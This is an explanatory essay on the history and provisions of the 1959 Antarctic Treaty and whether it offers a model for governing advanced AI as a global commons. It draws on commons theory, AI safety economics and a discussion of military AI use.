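# The Antarctic Treaty as a model for governing advanced AI as a global commons

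## What the Antarctic Treaty is and how it came about

The Antarctic Treaty is the international agreement that governs Antarctica. Twelve states signed it in Washington on 1 December 1959. They agreed to keep the continent free of military bases and nuclear explosions, freeze their territorial disputes, open their stations to one another's inspectors, and let scientists work anywhere south of 60°S. According to *Antarctic Arms Control at 60* (Musto, 2019), the treaty made Antarctica the only demilitarised continent and the world's first nuclear-weapon-free zone.

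Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now cite the treaty as a precedent for governing AI as a global commons, meaning an area or resource that many states use or depend on but no single state controls. How useful the precedent is depends partly on the circumstances that produced the treaty, which did not look promising in the mid-1950s.

### Seven claims and two reservations

By then seven states, known as the claimant states, had formally claimed territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. In 1924 Britain set out a claim to large parts of the continent, including most of the long peninsula that reaches towards South America. Chile and Argentina later claimed sectors that overlapped with the British one and with each other. Reynolds (1963), in *History of United States Policy in Antarctica*, a talk for the State Department,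 doubted that there could be "a more complicated claims picture".

The United States had explored the region for well over a century and claimed none of it. In 1924 Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that discovery, even with a formal taking of possession, gives no valid title unless settlement follows. This led to the policy Reynolds describes, under which the United States recognised no other country's claim, made none for the time being, and reserved all its rights. It repeated this position to Britain in 1934 and to France in 1939. The Soviet Union likewise had made no claim and recognised none, but it asserted a right to take part in any territorial settlement. Both positions lasted beyond the Cold War, and the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2023) still lists the United States and Russia as holding a "basis of claim".

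*Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)* (Boggs, 1957) presented the council's planners with a May 1957 draft of American policy on Antarctica, which was never adopted in that form. According to the draft, Antarctica had "little or no present economic value" and its strategic importance seemed remote, though new knowledge and technology might change both. Two large sectors still had no claimant. Argentina and Chile were the difficult cases because their governments felt strongly about their claims and the waters between South America and the peninsula had real strategic value.

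The United States had already tried to settle the dispute over claims. In 1948 it asked the claimant states about a United Nations trusteeship, under which an administering authority would have run Antarctica on the UN's behalf. When that failed, it proposed a condominium, in which the United States and the seven claimants would have merged their claims and governed jointly, but that failed too. In a later study of the condominium idea, attached to the 1957 draft, the State Department attributed the difficulty to the claimants' unwillingness, above all Chile's and Argentina's, to give up sovereign rights even to a body on which they would sit.

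According to Musto's *Cold Calculations*, India became the first country to suggest a ban on nuclear tests in Antarctica in February 1956, as part of a wider plan to demilitarise and internationalise the continent. Nobody had tested a nuclear weapon there or planned to, but Indian officials reasoned that the scale of the scientific preparations then under way showed a military interest as well. India tried to put Antarctica on the agenda of the UN General Assembly and then withdrew the proposal, but American officials kept the possibility of a UN debate in mind.

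### The International Geophysical Year and the Soviet stations

Those preparations were for the International Geophysical Year (IGY), a coordinated programme of observation of the Earth and its surroundings. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* traces it to 1950, when a scientific commission on the upper atmosphere proposed a third "Polar Year", modelled on the one held in 1932–33. As more countries joined, some objected to confining the work to the poles, and the organisers widened it to the whole planet. Sixty-seven nations took part in the IGY, which ran from 1 July 1957 to the end of December 1958 and was timed to coincide with a peak in sunspot activity. Its two main fields were Antarctica and outer space. The committee in charge represented international scientific unions rather than governments. The Soviet Union did not belong to the unions' parent council and joined through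 several of the council's subsidiary bodies.

Twelve countries worked in Antarctica during the International Geophysical Year: the seven claimant states, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The Soviet expeditions put their stations in the sector that Australia claimed, and the 1957 draft reported evidence that they meant to stay after the programme ended. Australia, New Zealand and Britain were alarmed. American officials worried about weapons, and also that Soviet activity on this scale could support a legal claim to territory that Western governments would find hard to refute.

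According to Musto, one reason the United States led the negotiations was the fear that the Soviet Union might soon deploy nuclear weapons in Antarctica. The CIA's *Soviet Reactions to Possible United States Actions on Antarctica*, an estimate from the same period, was more measured. It described the Soviet effort as impressive in size and found political, economic and military interests behind it, but counted science as a major interest too. The alarm was much more about what the Soviet Union might do after 1958 than about anything it had been seen doing. That made the problem easier to solve, because a ban on military bases would not require any country to dismantle one.

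### Keeping the Soviet Union out, or bringing it in

The first American plan, set out in the 1957 draft, included among its objectives a territorial solution that would keep control with the United States and friendly powers and exclude "our most probable enemies". The draft treated the question as "not whether to assert a claim but when". It suggested 1 January 1959, the day after the IGY ended, because an earlier announcement might wreck the scientific cooperation then going on with the Soviet Union. But the State Department's attached study conceded that a Western condominium would probably provoke a Soviet claim and would not make any Soviet scientists leave.

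Money was another consideration, and the United States was unlikely to want a long contest of rival bases. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that in June 1957 President Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations in Antarctica after the IGY, and that the Secretary of Defense complained about the cost of the policy under discussion.

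By January 1958, U.S. officials were asking whether they could control the Soviet Union better inside an international arrangement or outside it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958). Ambassador Paul Daniels, who ran the department's Antarctic diplomacy, argued that an international regime would avoid the sovereignty question and guarantee access to the whole continent. Admiral Burke of the Navy feared that the United States was "building a house on someone else's lot", because the Navy was spending heavily at McMurdo, on land that New Zealand claimed.

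The disagreement went up to the National Security Council that year, where John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, prevailed over the Joint Chiefs of Staff. In a record of the discussion published by the human-rights organisation ICAAD, Dulles backed a new policy that Daniels had largely worked out. The Joint Chiefs opposed it because they did not want the Soviet Union in any group that administered Antarctica, and Burke also warned that Moscow might propose the same scheme for other parts of the world.

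On 2 May 1958 the United States invited the other eleven IGY countries in Antarctica, including the Soviet Union, to negotiate. The next day Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*, proposed that the continent stay open to all nations for science and other peaceful work, and that the cooperation of the IGY continue after it ended. The IGY had already established who the participants would be, and they had been working together for a year.

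### The negotiation

The conference lasted about six weeks, but most of the bargaining came before it. Beck (1985), in *Preparatory meetings for the Antarctic Treaty, 1958–59*, dates the preliminary talks from May 1958 to October 1959. They were held in secret, according to *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice*, Time's report on the opening of the conference. The delegates therefore already had draft articles when they met in Washington on 15 October 1959. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation* reported that the conference used those drafts as a working document and split the subjects between two committees.

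Two years earlier, American planners had wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of Antarctica. Now the U.S. State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State*, which was part of the delegation's instructions, listed the Soviet Union and the seven claimant states as essential parties. The United States was not to sign without all eight. It was also to refuse any treaty that did not provide for peaceful use, an effective right of inspection, a freeze on claims and freedom of research.

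One of the late disputes was over nuclear explosions. Australia and Argentina jointly proposed banning non-military nuclear detonations and the disposal of nuclear waste "except after prior notice to and consultation among" the parties. Phleger explained in *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation* that the Soviet delegation wanted to remove the exception, arguing that allowing some explosions would undermine the article on peaceful use and make inspection harder. The final treaty contains a flat ban, for which Musto gives Argentina's delegation the most credit.

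### What the treaty contains

The treaty has a preamble and fourteen articles. The table follows the official English text in the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961). "Voting states" are those that the treaty entitles to take part in its regular meetings.

| Article | Content |
|---|---|
| I | Peaceful purposes only: no military bases, manoeuvres or weapons tests, though soldiers and military equipment may support science |
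| II | Freedom of scientific investigation, as during the IGY |
| III | Exchange of research plans, scientists and results, as far as feasible |
| IV | No state gives up its position on territorial claims, and no state may make or enlarge a claim while the treaty is in force |
| V | No nuclear explosions and no disposal of radioactive waste |
| VI | Applies south of 60° South, ice shelves included, without affecting rights on the high seas |
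| VII | Voting states may inspect any place at any time; all parties give advance notice of expeditions, stations and military personnel |
| VIII | Inspectors and exchanged scientists fall under the jurisdiction of their own country only |
| IX | Regular meetings; measures take effect when all voting states approve; states that join later gain a vote through substantial research |
| X | Parties make appropriate efforts to see that nobody acts against the treaty |
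| XI | Peaceful settlement of disputes; the International Court of Justice hears a case only if every party to the dispute consents |
| XII | Amendment by agreement of all voting states; after thirty years any of them may call a review conference |
| XIII | Open to any UN member, and to other states by invitation; entry into force once all twelve signatories ratify |
| XIV | English, French, Russian and Spanish texts equally authentic; the United States keeps the originals |

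The United States did not get everything it wanted. Its position paper favoured compulsory jurisdiction for the International Court of Justice, but under Article XI a dispute goes to the Court only if all the states involved consent. The paper also ruled out a clause that would admit countries with a "merely political interest" in Antarctica. Under the final text, any UN member can join, but a country that joins later has no vote until it does serious science there.

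Article XIII required all twelve signatories to ratify the treaty before it could enter into force, so any one of them could have blocked it by not ratifying. Britain ratified first, on 31 May 1960. The Dutch Treaty Database's *The Antartic Treaty* shows that Argentina, Australia and Chile, three of the seven claimant states, were the last to ratify, all on 23 June 1961, and the treaty entered into force that day.

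### Later agreements and membership

The parties have since added to these fourteen articles, and the 1959 treaty and the later agreements and decisions together form the Antarctic Treaty System. *The Antarctic Treaty System*, an official collection of its documents, lists the main agreements. The 1972 Convention for the Conservation of Antarctic Seals protects seals from a revival of commercial hunting. The 1980 Convention on the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources covers fish, krill and other life in the Southern Ocean. A 1988 convention would have regulated mining, but no state ratified it. The Protocol on Environmental Protection replaced it in 1991 and entered into force in 1998. The protocol bans mining and requires an assessment of environmental effects before work begins. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) counts more than 500 recommendations and other measures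 adopted at the regular meetings, on matters from protected areas to tourism.

As of April 2026, the treaty had 58 parties, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which hosted that year's meeting in Hiroshima. Twenty-nine of them, called Consultative Parties, can vote on decisions. These are the twelve original signatories, with Russia in the Soviet Union's place, and seventeen countries that joined later and qualified through their research. China and India, which both joined in 1983, are among the seventeen. The other 29 parties are bound by the treaty but have no vote.

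The number of voting members did not change in 2026. Canada, Belarus and Turkey sought consultative status at the Hiroshima meeting, but Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* (2026) reported that the meeting approved none of them. Decisions there require consensus, which means a proposal passes only if no Consultative Party objects.

### Advanced AI and who builds it

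Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems and the stronger ones that developers aim to build. Such a system starts as a very large set of numbers with no useful content. Developers feed it enormous quantities of text, images and computer code, and a training program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the system predicts that material well. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The finished numbers, called the model weights, fit on a few storage drives, and anybody who obtains them can copy them. Building these systems takes a fairly small number of highly skilled researchers and engineers. It also takes compute, the computing power that comes mostly from specialised chips. Developers house these chips by the tens or hundreds of thousands in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. The chips and buildings are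 heavy, expensive and hard to hide.

Private companies in very few countries do most of this work. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available systems come from the American developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and xAI, which is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, also build large models. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are some months behind and release the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Even fewer companies supply the chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, while Huawei is the main Chinese alternative.

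The case for international rules starts from the fact that an AI system can cause harm in countries that had no part in making it, for example by helping its users break into computer networks or design a pathogen. Some researchers also fear that developers will lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of scientists in signing a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. National laws can address only part of this problem, because a government that restrains its own companies has no assurance that a rival will do the same, and each can cite the other as a reason to go faster.

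## Whether advanced AI can be a global commons

Economists know the problem of rivals who each speed up because the others might. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a similar problem in a pasture open to every herder. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage to the grass, so the herd grows until the pasture fails. Hardin called this the tragedy of the commons. Several writers now propose treating AI as a global commons, but they mean very different things by the term. Some want to restrain AI, others want to open it to everybody, and few are thinking of Antarctica.

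### Two tests for a commons

In international law, a global commons is primarily a place. *Planetary Commons*, a statement from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), lists the high seas and deep seabed, outer space, Antarctica and the atmosphere, and describes them all as outside national jurisdiction. AI does not fit this definition, because data centres stand on the territory of particular states and the companies that run them answer to the courts there.

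Economists also ask whether a good is rival and whether it is excludable. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others, and excludable if somebody can keep others from using it at a reasonable cost. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), which traces the theory of public goods to Paul Samuelson's work in 1954, gives everyday examples of the four combinations. Food and cars are private goods, both rival and excludable. Cinemas and toll roads are club goods because the owner can turn people away, but one more customer takes little from the rest. Fish stocks and groundwater are common-pool resources because use depletes them and it is hard to keep people out. Street lighting and knowledge are public goods, neither rival nor excludable.

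*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a March 2025 paper led from Oxford by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, classes ocean fish stocks and "Antarctic resources" as common goods, its term for common-pool resources. It classes a stable climate and a low risk of world war as public goods.

The distinction matters because people overuse common-pool resources but undersupply public goods. Suppose an extra animal on a shared pasture earns its owner *b* and costs all *n* herders together *c* in lost grazing, shared equally. The owner bears only *c/n*, and so adds the animal whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, even though the group loses whenever *c* is greater than *b*. With ten herders, an animal that earns 100 and does 300 of damage costs its owner 30, so the owner adds it and the group ends up 200 poorer. People undersupply public goods because they can enjoy what others have paid for.

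In the tradition of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, "commons" also means a way of governing something, whatever kind of good it is. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) recounts how Ostrom's field studies answered Hardin. Hardin's pasture had no rules, whereas many real fisheries, forests and irrigation systems belong to a bounded community that makes its own, and some of these have lasted for centuries. Ostrom drew eight design principles from the long-lived cases, including clear boundaries around the resource and its users, a say in the rules for those affected, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that rise with the offence.

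### What the proposals mean by the word

Garcia (2023) is mainly concerned with peace in *A global framework to govern military AI*, the closing chapter of a book on the military AI race. Garcia places "AI as a global common" under an emerging norm of peaceful use, together with a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The framework also includes precautionary action and an assessment of the risks to strategic stability. Garcia lists Antarctica among earlier cases of cooperation that offer lessons, along with ocean law, the repair of the ozone layer, the Arctic, outer space and the ban on nuclear tests.

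According to Allison Pytlak's review in *Global Policy*, Garcia finds that the cases in the book share precaution, a role for scientists, the creation of "spheres of peace" and frameworks to reduce distrust. These features fit the Antarctic Treaty well. But Pytlak also notes that the book is mainly about autonomous weapons. States could ban a weapon without deciding who owns AI, so Garcia's proposal is best read as a claim about how states should use the technology.

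Tzimas, a scholar at the University of Macedonia in Greece, proposes a legal status for AI in *Artificial Intelligence as Global Commons and the "International Law Supremacy" Principle* (2018). AI that has become more than an ordinary object but is not yet autonomous enough to count as a legal person would be *res communis*, a thing that belongs to everyone. One reason is that an AI system may invent something its programmers never directed it towards, and a patent would then give its owner an unearned advantage. Another is that a technology with such large consequences should not depend on private ambition for profit.

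Tzimas names the high seas, outer space and Antarctica as the usual global commons and concedes that AI "could barely be described as such". What the paper borrows is a set of rules, taken from the common heritage of mankind, the legal principle that a resource belongs to humanity and that its benefits must be shared. The principle has five elements:

- nobody owns the resource, and the international community as a whole manages it;
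- it is of interest to people everywhere;
- all parties share the economic benefit;
- all use is peaceful;
- research is open to all parties.

The case for applying these rules to AI rests on the technology's importance to humanity, not on any likeness to Antarctica.

Khong and Su (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as A Common Heritage of Mankind*, use the same principle for nearly the opposite purpose. Tzimas wants public control over a technology that could become dangerous, while Khong and Su want to free basic components of AI from intellectual property rights so that more people can experiment and build new applications. They discuss open-access and open-data licences as ways of doing this.

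Amandeep Singh Gill, who became the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy in 2022, is closer to Khong and Su. In an essay for the Geneva Graduate Institute, Gill (2021) suggested that treating data and AI as global commons could help them benefit all of humanity. A commons in this sense is something that ought to serve everybody. Gill objected that countries develop and govern AI in fragments, and proposed shared vocabulary and values along with digital public infrastructure. *Conceptual and normative approaches to AI governance for a global digital ecosystem* (Gill and Germann, 2021) starts from human rights and the protection of personal data, and places AI among digital public goods that would help meet the UN's development goals.

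The broadest proposal to treat AI as a global commons is *Governing artificial intelligence for planetary health* (Creutzig, Denton and colleagues, 2026), published in *Lancet Planetary Health*. It sorts the risks of AI into social, planetary and safety domains and argues that governments should treat AI as a commons because these domains affect one another. It attributes much of the risk to the pursuit of monopoly power over AI and to a media environment full of AI. It argues that regulating data, energy and compute can address all three domains. It also calls for limits on agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own, and incentives for social media algorithms that reduce polarisation. The paper uses "global commons" to mean coordinated regulation, covering far more than the Antarctic Treaty was meant to.

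Garrido-Merchán instead follows Ostrom, describing a commons-governed AI institution as one in which a defined community pools a resource and decides for itself who may use it, who must contribute and who benefits. The paper sets five layers of AI (data, compute, models, knowledge and energy) against Ostrom's eight principles, making a grid of forty cells in which to place real institutions. Examples include member-owned data cooperatives and the BigScience collaboration, which built an openly licensed language model on a public supercomputer. *AI as commons*, in Internet Policy Review, similarly calls for shared computing cooperatives and local registries of models. Communities could set up such bodies without a treaty, and frontier AI companies could carry on as before.

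Garcia and Tzimas both mention Antarctica. It does not appear in the abstracts of Khong and Su, Creutzig and colleagues or Garrido-Merchán, nor in the summary of Gill's essay. Other writers on AI treaties tend to use different precedents. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* reports that Verity Harding, then a researcher at DeepMind, took the space treaty as a roadmap. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists the precedents that scholars use when they design international AI institutions. The list includes the civil aviation organisation ICAO, the climate panel IPCC, the physics laboratory CERN and various arms control agreements, but not Antarctica.

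### Applying the tests to the parts of AI

Advanced AI combines several quite different things, and the answer changes from one to the next.

| Part of AI | Is it rival? | Can others be shut out? | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No, copying leaves the original intact | Partly: open web text is hard to close off, private archives are not | Part public, part club |
| Compute | Yes, a chip busy with one job cannot do another | Yes | Private |
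| Closed model weights | No, though running them uses compute | Yes, the developer sells access | Club |
| Openly released weights | No | No, once copies are in circulation | Public |
| Safety knowledge | No | Only while its holder keeps it secret | Public once published |
| A world free of AI catastrophe | No | No | Public |

None of the rows describes a common-pool resource, a category that includes fish stocks and Antarctic resources, and compute is the furthest from being one. Garrido-Merchán, citing earlier work by Sastry and colleagues, describes compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable. He considers it the layer where a commons is hardest to sustain, because suppliers who can easily meter its use can also easily deny access to it.

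Whether model weights are a club good or a public good depends on the developer, who can keep them behind a paid service, give them to selected users or publish them. Publishing makes them a public good, and the developer cannot reverse it.

Garrido-Merchán would object to the table. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but somebody has to clean, document and host it and defend its licence, and that labour is limited. A benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, loses its value without maintenance because its questions end up in training data. Each layer is therefore "subtractable" in some respect, which on this view is enough to make it a commons. This is a good reason for the people who depend on a dataset to share its upkeep, but a weak one for an international treaty, since almost everything needs upkeep and private owners maintain a great deal of it well. The energy layer is rival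 in the ordinary sense, but disputes over electricity and cooling water are mostly local or national, and climate agreements already cover the global problem, carbon.

### Shared exposure to risk

The last row of the table nonetheless gives the best support for calling advanced AI a commons, as a comparison with climate shows. A stable climate is a public good, but the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon before the climate changes is a common-pool resource, because each country's emissions leave less room for the others and no country can stop the rest from emitting. Risk from AI can work the same way. If there is a limit to the total danger people will accept, a developer who takes a risk uses up some of that margin for everyone.

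Agafonow and Pérez, in a 2026 article in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, draw this distinction for artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across most intellectual work. They call the race to build it an "additive" tragedy of the commons because developers add danger to a shared world, whereas Hardin's herders take grass from a shared pasture. If ten developers each run an independent 1% risk of causing a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is about 9.6% (1 − 0.99^10), even though each can truthfully call its own share small. The total would be lower if all ten risks came from the same flaw, because the risks would overlap.

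AI companies also face the herder's incentives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, which leaves companies with too little reason to pay for preventing them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative once the market exceeds a critical size, yet firms still race. A firm in that position would gain little from stopping if its rivals carried on. The paper finds that consolidation, regulation of resources, devices that let firms commit themselves, and cautious entry by a public developer can each help in some environments.

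How closely advanced AI resembles a commons depends on whether anybody can stop others from building it. That may be possible, since so few companies make the chips. Agafonow and Pérez themselves want governments to control critical microchips as tightly as uranium and to reserve them for authorised laboratories. If that worked, building AGI would be more like a licensed hazardous industry than a commons. People elsewhere would still be exposed to whatever the licensed laboratories did, and they would have no vote in the country that issued the licences. An international agreement would have to address this exposure.

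An agreement need not include every country exposed to AI's harms. *Global, selective, or both?*, a study of cooperation on AI, accepts that these harms cross borders and that global cooperation is the most effective way to deal with them, but argues that a smaller group can do useful work even on a global problem. The Antarctic Treaty is an example, since twelve states demilitarised a continent on behalf of everyone else.

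### Safety as something to supply

Blomquist and fifteen co-authors, several of them at Chinese institutions, instead ask how the world could get more AI safety, and they treat safety itself as the public good. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost while its competitors and the public share the benefit, so each company has a reason to wait for others to invest. Governments are also tempted to wait when they fear that a rival will spend on offensive capabilities instead of safety.

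*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes a similar view of safety research. Companies probably do too little exploratory safety research because it has high upfront costs and its results also benefit other firms. Public grants are the standard remedy. The paper also suggests requiring AI companies to buy insurance from a mutual insurer they would own together, which would in effect make them pay for joint safety research.

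Blomquist and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a shared result can depend on individual efforts. In an aggregate effort, the result depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, as when many countries work out common standards for assessing AI. In a weakest-link problem, it depends on the smallest effort, because unsafe development in one place endangers people everywhere. In a best-shot problem, it depends only on the most successful effort. For example, if one laboratory discovered a method of formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, everyone could use it.

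If this view is right, the Antarctic Treaty is a less obvious model. Its main provisions restrain states by forbidding military bases, nuclear explosions and new territorial claims, and it doesn't require anyone to pay into a common programme. A best-shot problem calls for concentrating money and talent in one place, for which CERN would be a better guide. The closest the treaty comes to this is the exchange of scientific results under Article III. The treaty is much more relevant to a weakest-link problem. One state with missiles on the ice would have spoiled the demilitarisation of Antarctica for all the others, so providing that good depended on restraint by every party. Preventing an AI catastrophe probably has a large weakest-link element, and to that extent the two views recommend the same thing.

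Researchers disagree about what governments should share. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that certain safety advances give little competitive edge, and compares them to the aviation safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Blomquist and colleagues are less confident. They describe a "safety-capability paradox", in which work that makes AI safer also makes it more powerful. They think governments could separate things such as testing protocols, incident response plans and shutdown mechanisms from capability. They do not think the same of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or of methods for supervising very capable systems. Those two areas bear most on the fear of losing control of AI, so a state that regards AI as a source of military advantage would have the strongest motive to withhold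 the knowledge that others most need.

Blomquist and colleagues also raise a political objection to their own framing. A few companies and states create most of the risk, and they may find it easier to avoid their responsibility for safety if everybody shares it. Poorer countries may see safety rules as a barrier to their development, as many saw emissions limits in the climate negotiations. Both points apply equally to the commons label. Hardin's herders all did the same damage, but most countries have added nothing to the risk from advanced AI.

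The Oxford view fits the economists' definitions better, since safety knowledge and freedom from catastrophe are public goods. The commons argument, however, better describes the act of adding to a shared danger, and it supports limits on dangerous development. It does not support the idea that humanity should own the models or that developers should publish them, and publishing them would make any later limit harder to enforce.

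### Antarctica is a doubtful commons too

The states with the most at stake in Antarctica have never agreed that it is a commons. Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty leaves the seven territorial claims in place. If Australia's claim is valid, its sector is Australian territory and not a global commons. Only one large sector, in West Antarctica, is unclaimed.

*The commons institution of Antarctica* (2021) avoids the problem by applying Ostrom's theory. It starts from the absence of any universally recognised sovereignty and calls Antarctica a "unique kind of a global commons", whose resources a well-defined group of states has managed quite successfully. This claim is about how the parties behave, so it can be true whoever owns the land. It also means that Antarctica remains a commons only as long as the group keeps working together. In *Antarctica beyond Consensus*, Kelly also describes the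 continent as a commons, and warns that states increasingly use the consensus rule to delay and block decisions.

Antarctica fits the definition of common heritage less well. It clearly meets three of the five elements that Tzimas lists: peaceful use, open research and universal interest, since the treaty's preamble refers to all mankind. It fails on ownership and management, because the territorial claims remain and 29 Consultative Parties make the decisions. Other countries once challenged this arrangement at the United Nations. It also fails on sharing the economic benefit, because the parties have banned mining and the countries that fish in the Southern Ocean keep what they catch.

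The Antarctic Treaty is a precedent for states accepting common rules on peace and research despite disagreeing about ownership. Making AI common heritage, with humanity as the owner and a share of the profits for all, is a more ambitious goal, and Antarctica is not an example of that working.

AI also differs from Antarctica in that there is little disagreement over ownership to set aside. Rival governments reject each other's titles to Antarctic land, but no government denies that OpenAI or Anthropic owns the weights of its own models. PIK's idea of "planetary commons" may suit AI better than the older list of global commons, which covers places beyond national borders. It extends the term to natural systems inside a state's territory on which the rest of the world depends, and it gives that state duties of stewardship towards others. Applied to AI, it would leave the data centres and models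 with their present owners, but the United States and China would owe other countries some care over the dangers they pose.

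## Banning military activity

The states that signed the Antarctic Treaty could not agree on who owned the continent, but they agreed to keep their military rivalry out of it, mainly through two articles. Article I bans military activity, and whether an activity breaks the ban depends largely on its purpose. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste, whatever their purpose. A ban on some part of AI could depend on purpose or apply regardless of it.

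### What Articles I and V prohibit

Under Article I, Antarctica "shall be used for peaceful purposes only". The article prohibits "any measures of a military nature" and gives bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon as examples. The official text (United Nations Treaty Series, 1961) introduces these examples with "inter alia" and "such as", so other measures can also break the rule.

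The article then permits soldiers and military equipment for research "or for any other peaceful purpose". Without this provision the United States would have had trouble running its programme, because the Navy supplied its stations. Article VII also requires each party to tell the others in advance about any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

Applying Article V requires no judgement about purpose, because it bans all nuclear explosions in Antarctica. In the late 1950s American engineers planned to dig a harbour in Alaska with nuclear explosives. Article V would forbid even a civilian project like that on the Antarctic coast. It does not forbid nuclear reactors, and the US Navy ran one at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972. Under Article V, if all the Consultative Parties join a treaty on nuclear explosions or radioactive waste, that treaty's rules also apply in Antarctica.

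Because Article VI leaves rights on the high seas untouched, warships can still sail in the Southern Ocean.

### Equipment with two uses

The treaty does not define "peaceful purposes" or "measures of a military nature". Hemmings (2020), in *Challenges to Substantive Demilitarisation in the Antarctic Treaty Area*, calls the result a "functional gap", because Article I bans military measures but allows military personnel and equipment for any peaceful purpose.

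The gap between what inspectors can see and how equipment is used hardly matters for a fort or a missile test, but it matters for dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. A satellite in polar orbit passes near the South Pole on every circuit, so Antarctica is a convenient place to receive its images, and one dish can receive images of both sea ice and a foreign naval base. A ground receiver that helps geologists measure a glacier's movement can also help correct the signals of navigation satellites, which guide missiles as well as ships. Inspectors can see the dish and the receiver, but not who later uses the data in another country.

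Hemmings regards the existing rules as "limited and contingent" and no longer adequate. The parties have not updated them in sixty years, although military activity has changed and the rivalry between China and the West has reached Antarctica. Hemmings also sees signs that some states are involving their armed forces more deeply in their Antarctic programmes. Bateman (2012), in *Strategic competition and emerging security risks*, had earlier pointed to competition between rising powers, especially China and India. Bateman was also concerned about states' use of coastguards to enforce the law in Antarctic waters and private contractors for a range of military tasks, because it is unclear whether Article I covers them. Bateman expected demilitarisation to become harder to guarantee, particularly if the parties read "measures of a military nature" broadly.

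McGee and Liu (2019) take a more favourable view in *The challenges for antarctic governance in the early twenty-first century*. They find that the treaty has effectively demilitarised the continent and directed all human presence there towards peaceful use and research. This is hard to dispute for bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. The doubts concern equipment whose purpose is ambiguous, and the parties have so far tolerated them, probably because a dish in Antarctica adds little to the power of a state that has many others elsewhere. A ban on military AI would face this ambiguity in most cases.

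### Armed forces already use AI

In 1959 the parties had very little to disarm. Antarctica had seen naval exercises, and in 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of a British one at Hope Bay, but no government relied on weapons kept there for its defence. The treaty mainly had to keep new weapons out. AI's first big difference from Antarctica is that armed forces already use it in war.

Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, describes decision support systems as the main military use of AI. These systems analyse intelligence data and give commanders recommendations, and several countries now use them on the battlefield. Armed forces value their speed, which also puts pressure on adversaries to adopt them. Garcia fears that commanders will rely on the recommendations because they have no time to check them. Garcia considers the use of AI in nuclear command the gravest danger,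 since a false alarm could leave leaders minutes to react. Garcia also expects governments to find these systems hard to remove once armed forces have built their routines around them.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is the best-known case. American forces used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts based on US officials blame outdated intelligence, warnings that nobody acted on and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence,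 Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, as saying in June that a human makes the final decision. Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

This dispute bears directly on verifying a treaty. Nobody doubts that the strike happened or that the Americans were using Maven, yet months later outsiders still cannot establish what the software contributed, and the company that made the underlying model could not either. Foreign inspectors looking for a breach would usually start with much less information.

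### A ban on all military use

The closest equivalent of Article I would reserve advanced AI for peaceful purposes, much like Garcia's norm of peaceful use. It would forbid armed forces to use advanced AI to choose targets, plan operations, analyse intelligence or attack computer networks. It would probably need an exception for military hospitals and disaster relief, like the one for soldiers in Antarctica, and this would lead to the same arguments about purpose.

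Breaches of a ban on military uses of AI would be very difficult to detect. A military base in Antarctica is visible as a group of buildings on empty ice, but a military use of AI can be a question that an officer types into the same model that an accountant is using for a tax return. Both uses can run on the same weights in the same data centre. Unless they could read the conversation, other states would have to rely on leaks, spies or evidence from the battlefield.

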